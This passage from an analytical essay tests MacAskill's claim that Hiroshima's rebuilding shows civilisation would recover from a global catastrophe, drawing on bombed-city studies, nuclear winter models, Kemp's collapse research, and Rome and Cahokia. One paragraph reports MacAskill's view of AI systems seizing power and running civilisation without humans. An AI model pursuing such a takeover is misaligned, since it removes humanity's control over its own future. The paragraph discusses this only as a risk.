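The evidence about expectations is thinner. Nobody surveyed what residents expected in 1946, and *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* estimates its model's main forces from years after the recovery. The abstract of a May 2024 conference version says only that expectations "might have selected" the outcome. Still, the study gives the quick repairs in MacAskill's list a role that Davis and Weinstein's account does not. One streetcar shuttle moved few people, but it may have helped persuade others that the city would recover.

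### Other bombed places

MacAskill cites two further studies. In 2008 Davis and Weinstein studied Japan again, using data on eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. They found that bombed cities typically regained both their populations and the particular industries they had before. They found no evidence that the bombing had moved cities into a different stable pattern. This result is compatible with the second solution in Takeda and Yamagishi's model, despite some tension between them. An alternative outcome can be possible even if no city ended up there, especially if people everywhere expected their cities to recover.

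In a 2011 study, Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland used American military records of where bombs fell to compare 584 districts in Vietnam. They found no robust lasting effect of bombing on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002. Vietnam was far poorer than Japan and had a very different government, so this result extends the pattern of recovery to quite different conditions. But the study also compares places within one country, so it would miss any harm that the war did to all of Vietnam.

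Laos is the main counterexample. Juan Felipe Riaño and Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that the areas the United States bombed most heavily between 1964 and 1973 were still poorer about half a century later. Many of the bombs never exploded and remain in the soil, where they kill people and make farming dangerous. In Hiroshima, by contrast, radiation at the hypocentre had fallen to a thousandth of its initial level after a day and a millionth after a week, according to the city government. Davis and Weinstein's theory predicts recovery from temporary shocks, whereas unexploded bombs are still causing harm in parts of Laos.

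Takeda and Yamagishi observe that studies of wartime destruction typically find only temporary effects, whereas studies of other shocks often find lasting ones. They suggest that people tend to expect rebuilding after a war but may not after other upheavals. In one example of lasting effects, *Urban Reconstruction and Population Redistribution* (2026) found that the area of Tokyo burned in the 1923 earthquake still had fewer households in 1935 than before the disaster. It concluded that a city centre can regain its population while the make-up of its households changes permanently.

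### What the studies imply for conclusion A

The evidence strongly supports Conclusion A, that local catastrophes rarely cause lasting collapse, when the destruction is sudden and the country around it keeps functioning. That support comes mainly from the 303 cities. Hiroshima adds an extreme case, and Nagasaki, which MacAskill did not choose as an example, also supports the conclusion.

However, the evidence supports a narrower claim than A as worded. Davis and Weinstein found that people repopulate damaged places. No Japanese city had to restore industrial production without outside help, because factories, fuel and skilled workers survived elsewhere in the country. Laos shows that A should also be limited to places where the damage stops. If Takeda and Yamagishi are right, a good harbour and a short war may not be enough, because people must also believe that others will come back.

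## Does a rebuilt city show that civilisation would recover from a global catastrophe?

Conclusion A was that local catastrophes rarely cause lasting collapse. Conclusion B, that civilisation would probably recover from a global catastrophe, is a much bigger claim. Hiroshima's rebuilding can support it only if a ruined world would recover in the way a ruined city does.

Few critics discuss Hiroshima by name. Scott Alexander quotes the passage at length, but with approval. The philosopher Eric Schliesser does not mention the city in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), and neither do Rupert Read and a co-author in their review of the book. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, mentions the atomic bombings in the introduction to *Goliath’s Curse* (2025), but as an example of uncivilised conduct, not of recovery. Schliesser objects to MacAskill's wider treatment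 of risk, and Kemp's book is a history of collapse, so applying their arguments to Hiroshima requires a further inference.

### Help from outside

When the bomb fell in 1945, Hiroshima held around 350,000 of Japan's roughly 72 million people, or about one in two hundred. Some people elsewhere in the country sent rice, rescue teams and electricity, and many later moved to the city. After a worldwide disaster, every city might need such help at once, with nobody able to provide it.

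MacAskill's best reply is that even a global catastrophe would probably be uneven. In his notes to What We Owe The Future, he lists countries that have no mutual protection alliance with a nuclear power, among them Mexico, Indonesia, South Africa, Ghana and Thailand. He also points to places that produce far more food than they need. Australian farms produce about six times as many calories as Australians eat, and New Zealand's about four times. Those ratios include animal feed, biofuel crops and waste, so they overstate how many extra people the farms could feed today, but in an emergency people could eat much of the grain now grown for animals. (Australia is an American ally, so it might not escape attack.)

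If a few such countries kept their factories and power stations running, industrial civilisation would not have collapsed. The spared regions are a stronger argument for B than any rebuilt city, because that argument doesn't depend on anyone starting again from ruins.

However, these countries would lose much of their trade. Many factories hold less than a month's supply of critical parts. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, plants on several continents closed because they ran out of hard drives and other components. Without imported parts, even a country that was never bombed could lose the ability to repair its power stations.

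Hiroshima had outside help from the first day, so its recovery doesn't show whether a country could cope without any. We can't know how the city's people would have done alone. This objection doesn't show that B is false, but it removes most of the support that B could get from Hiroshima.

### One bomb and ten thousand

Kemp puts the world's stockpile at around 10,000 nuclear warheads. If each were only as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, together they would have the force of 150 million tonnes of TNT. Many are far more powerful, though not all are ready to fire.

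Estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill vary widely. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated in 2019 that an all-out war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people. That is under 1 percent of humanity, a smaller share than the Second World War killed. Other studies cited in MacAskill's notes estimate that a Russian attack on the United States alone would kill tens to hundreds of millions, depending on the targets.

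For her work on recovery, Rodriguez considered much worse cases. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of podcast interviews, she describes three scenarios:

- A pandemic kills half of humanity but leaves buildings and machines intact.
- A nuclear war and the famine after it kill 90 percent and destroy much infrastructure, and the climate takes five to ten years to recover.
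- Nuclear and biological weapons together kill 99.99 percent, leaving about 800,000 people.

These death tolls are assumptions chosen to test recovery, not forecasts. Famine accounts for most of the difference between 51 million deaths and the death of 90 percent of humanity, and the famine depends on nuclear winter.

Scientists have argued since the 1980s about nuclear winter, the theory that burning cities would send soot above the rain clouds, where nothing would wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. MacAskill cites climate models by Alan Robock, Joshua Coupe and colleagues that predict severe cooling, but adds that such models are controversial and that some others predict much less cooling. In 2018, for example, Jon Reisner and colleagues simulated a war fought with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs and found that too little soot would rise high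 enough to affect the global climate much.

Part of the difficulty is predicting how cities burn. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki, which was hit by a more powerful bomb, did not. Two cities can't settle the question, but they show that the number of bombs alone is a poor basis for estimating the amount of soot.

Even a severe nuclear winter would end after five to ten years, and Davis and Weinstein found that Japanese cities recovered from temporary shocks. A defender of MacAskill could argue from this that civilisation would recover too, but survivors would need food during the cold years. Hiroshima went hungry for more than two years, even though farmers in the rest of Japan were still harvesting crops. If harvests failed across most of the world, many of the people who might have rebuilt would starve first.

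### Linked risks

Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats dangers as separate when one could easily bring on another. His main example is the effort to stop burning fossil fuels. MacAskill says that a breakdown in international cooperation or a long technological stagnation could stall this effort, and puts the chance of each at around one in three. Schliesser finds it odd to treat the two as independent, and adds that a breakdown leading to world war would rule out decarbonisation.

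The size of the error depends on how closely the risks are linked. The chance of both disasters happening is one in nine if they are independent and one in three if they always occur together. Schliesser doesn't mention that closer links also raise the chance of avoiding both, from four in nine to six in nine. But the higher chance of both happening probably matters more for recovery, since a society that could survive either disaster might not survive both.

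MacAskill is less guilty of treating risks as independent than Schliesser's criticism suggests. He can give each risk its own probability without assuming that they are independent. Elsewhere in the book he reports a 23 percent chance of a third world war by 2050 and says that such a war would raise many other risks, as Schliesser acknowledges. His biggest doubt about recovery, described in his 2022 interview, also involves one catastrophe following another.

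The criticism works better against MacAskill's discussion of climate change. He finds it hard to see how even seven to ten degrees of warming could lead "directly" to civilisational collapse, but the main danger may be indirect. Schliesser expects climate change to cause civil war, famine and emigration in the countries it hits hardest, and he faults MacAskill for having no theory of how international institutions would respond.

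Hiroshima experienced linked disasters on a small scale when the bomb's damage to telephone lines made the September typhoon more dangerous. The city recovered from both, but it had support from the rest of Japan.

The recovery argument does not cover a takeover by artificial intelligence. In chapter 4, MacAskill treats such a takeover as a question of which civilisation continues, since AI systems that seized power could keep industry and technology going without us. Survivors' skills and libraries would not solve this, because the AI systems would still control the world that people would need to rebuild. In one of his notes, MacAskill considers a society of AIs that reason morally and remain open to changing their minds, and says he feels "clueless" about whether it would turn out better or worse than a world tied to human values.

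### Falling to a small population

Matthew van der Merwe's point in note 6.66, that falling to a low population may be more dangerous than starting from one, also counts against conclusion B. MacAskill's comparison with body weight illustrates the point but doesn't explain what would go wrong. Kemp's work offers an explanation.

Kemp partly agrees with conclusion A. He defines societal collapse as a relatively quick and lasting breakdown of a society's government, economy, population and other sources of power together. By this definition Hiroshima did not collapse, since the Japanese state survived. He also thinks the collapse of many past societies left ordinary people better off. A decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, he writes, deaths in childbirth were down by 30 percent and infant mortality by 24 percent. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that people also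 grew taller after the fall of Rome, though less crowding and disease might account for that as well as freedom from Roman taxes.

Kemp expects the next collapse to be much worse. The Irish Times' 2025 review of his book, *Goliath's Curse*, explains that the chapter "The Rungless Ladder" compares civilisation to a badly designed ladder whose rungs break away once people have climbed them. Someone who slips near the bottom doesn't fall far, but we are now near the top. Kemp speculates that a plague like the Black Death would make us "fall apart in a way that medieval Europe did not". If he is right, MacAskill can't assume that modern societies would cope with mass death as well as medieval Europe did.

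Kemp gave three reasons for his pessimism in an interview for Damian Carrington's *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (2025). Collapses bring surges of violence as elites try to keep their power, and elites now have nuclear weapons instead of swords. In the past, people could go back to farming or to hunting and gathering, but most people now do specialised work and depend on global infrastructure. The threats are also larger. The climatic changes that contributed to earlier collapses usually shifted temperatures by about one degree in one region, whereas we face a change of three degrees worldwide.

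The second reason is the most relevant to Hiroshima. When the mayor asked hungry residents to move to the countryside in 1946, there were still farms for them to go to. More than half of humanity has lived in cities since about 2008, and Kemp expects the share to reach two-thirds by 2050. Many city dwellers would have no farm to go to after a global catastrophe.

Kemp made a similar argument in a 2019 essay for Aeon. He noted that few people today know how even a zip works, because groups and institutions now hold much of the knowledge that individuals once had. He also pointed to the New York blackout of 1977, when police arrested 4,500 looters, and suggested that most people there would hardly have noticed a power cut a century earlier. The looting is weaker evidence than the dependence on electricity. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp himself criticises the popular belief that disasters set off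 mass panic and disorder. In Hiroshima, the bank paid people on their word and streetcar crews let those without money ride free, which supports his criticism.

#### Who would still know how to farm?

The best answer to Kemp is that billions of people do not depend so heavily on modern technology. According to MacAskill's notes, about two billion people in developing countries live in households that farm less than two hectares. If a disaster killed 99 percent of every group, about 20 million of the 80 million survivors would come from these households. Their share would be larger after a war that hit rich countries hardest, and might be smaller after a famine in poor countries. Some of these farmers rely on bought seed, fertiliser or fuel, so they would struggle too, but they would already know how to farm.

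Survivors might also skip some stages of technological development. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about restarting civilisation after a collapse, told 80,000 Hours that survivors would have to rebuild along a different path from the one history took. Some discoveries took centuries of trial and error but make sense as soon as someone explains them, so a few surviving books or teachers could save a lot of time.

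In note 6.76, MacAskill cautions that we can't assume farming societies will eventually industrialise, because people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were still nowhere near industrial technology. He thinks survivors of a catastrophe would face fewer obstacles because knowledge of industrial processes would probably still exist. This seems right, but to make steel, for example, survivors would also need enough workers, ore and fuel.

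It is less clear how strongly Kemp doubts recovery. His British publisher, Penguin, says that a future collapse will "likely be global, swift and irreversible", but Penguin Random House says in its American summary that it would likely be "long-lasting". In his Aeon essay, Kemp wrote only that it was not clear we could recover if industrial society collapsed. His arguments give good reason to expect a deep and deadly collapse, but less reason to think that nobody would ever rebuild. Only a permanent loss would refute conclusion B.

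### Rome and Cahokia

MacAskill says in note 6.38 that he chose fast recoveries for his Hiroshima passage. Choosing slow ones could make recovery look very different. Rome shrank by 97 percent to 30,000 people, according to Kemp, and did not regain its peak population until modern times.

Cahokia, in what is now the United States, never recovered. At its height, around 1050 to 1100, it had 10,000 to 15,000 people and a large complex of earthen pyramids. Its population later halved within fifty years, and just over a century after that the site was empty.

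In MacAskill's defence, he doesn't hide slow recoveries, since he opens his chapter with Rome. The 303 Japanese cities also support conclusion A better than any hand-picked example could. Many of the people Rome and Cahokia lost had moved elsewhere, so the fall in each city's population is not a death toll.

But the contrast with Rome is a problem for conclusion B. Rome grew so large partly because conquests paid for free grain for its citizens. Once the western empire broke up, the city no longer had the system that fed it. Hiroshima lost most of its buildings, but the country around it survived. The two cases suggest that a city recovers when the wider system survives, but may not recover for a very long time when that system fails. A global catastrophe would put the wider system at risk, so Rome may be a better guide than Hiroshima to recovery from one.

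Kemp describes studies by Marten Scheffer and colleagues of early farming societies in Europe and the American Southwest, which took longer and longer to recover from shocks before they broke down. This suggests that slow recovery is a warning of fragility and, by the same reasoning, that a society that recovers quickly still has some strength. Hiroshima's quick recovery may therefore be evidence that Japan in 1945 was further from collapse than it looked. It doesn't show how large a shock would have caused collapse, or what would have happened afterwards.

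### How long could recovery take?

Conclusion B puts no time limit on recovery. MacAskill cautiously guesses that the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps 500 million years, so on his view a recovery that took ten thousand years would still save nearly all of the future. B could therefore be true even if recovery from a global catastrophe were far slower than Hiroshima's.

Recovery might be very slow. According to MacAskill's notes, the population grew by an average of 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and 1700. At that rate, 80 million survivors would take about 11,500 years to become eight billion. At 1 percent a year, they would take about 460. Industry could restart with fewer than eight billion people, but a larger population would help by allowing more specialised work and producing more new ideas. In their essay *Depopulation and Longtermism*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears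 argue that technological progress depends on population size, and that we can't assume the population would grow back.

During a long delay, the buildings and machines that survivors inherited would also decay. MacAskill notes that modern reinforced concrete begins to degrade after only about twenty years, unlike the Roman concrete that still stands. The buildings and machines would be most useful in the first few decades, when there were fewest people to use them. After that, recovery would depend more on seeds, books and what parents taught their children.

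MacAskill himself worries that a lack of coal could hinder recovery. The first industrial societies relied on coal that was easy to reach, and we have already burned a lot of it. Survivors might find enough for one recovery, but if they used it up and civilisation fell again, the next survivors would have less. This is one reason, besides climate change, that he wants countries to stop burning fossil fuels now. Hiroshima's recovery is not evidence against this worry, because its people never had to restart industry without fossil fuels. Charcoal made from wood could replace some of the coal, but it is unclear whether it could power a second industrial revolution.
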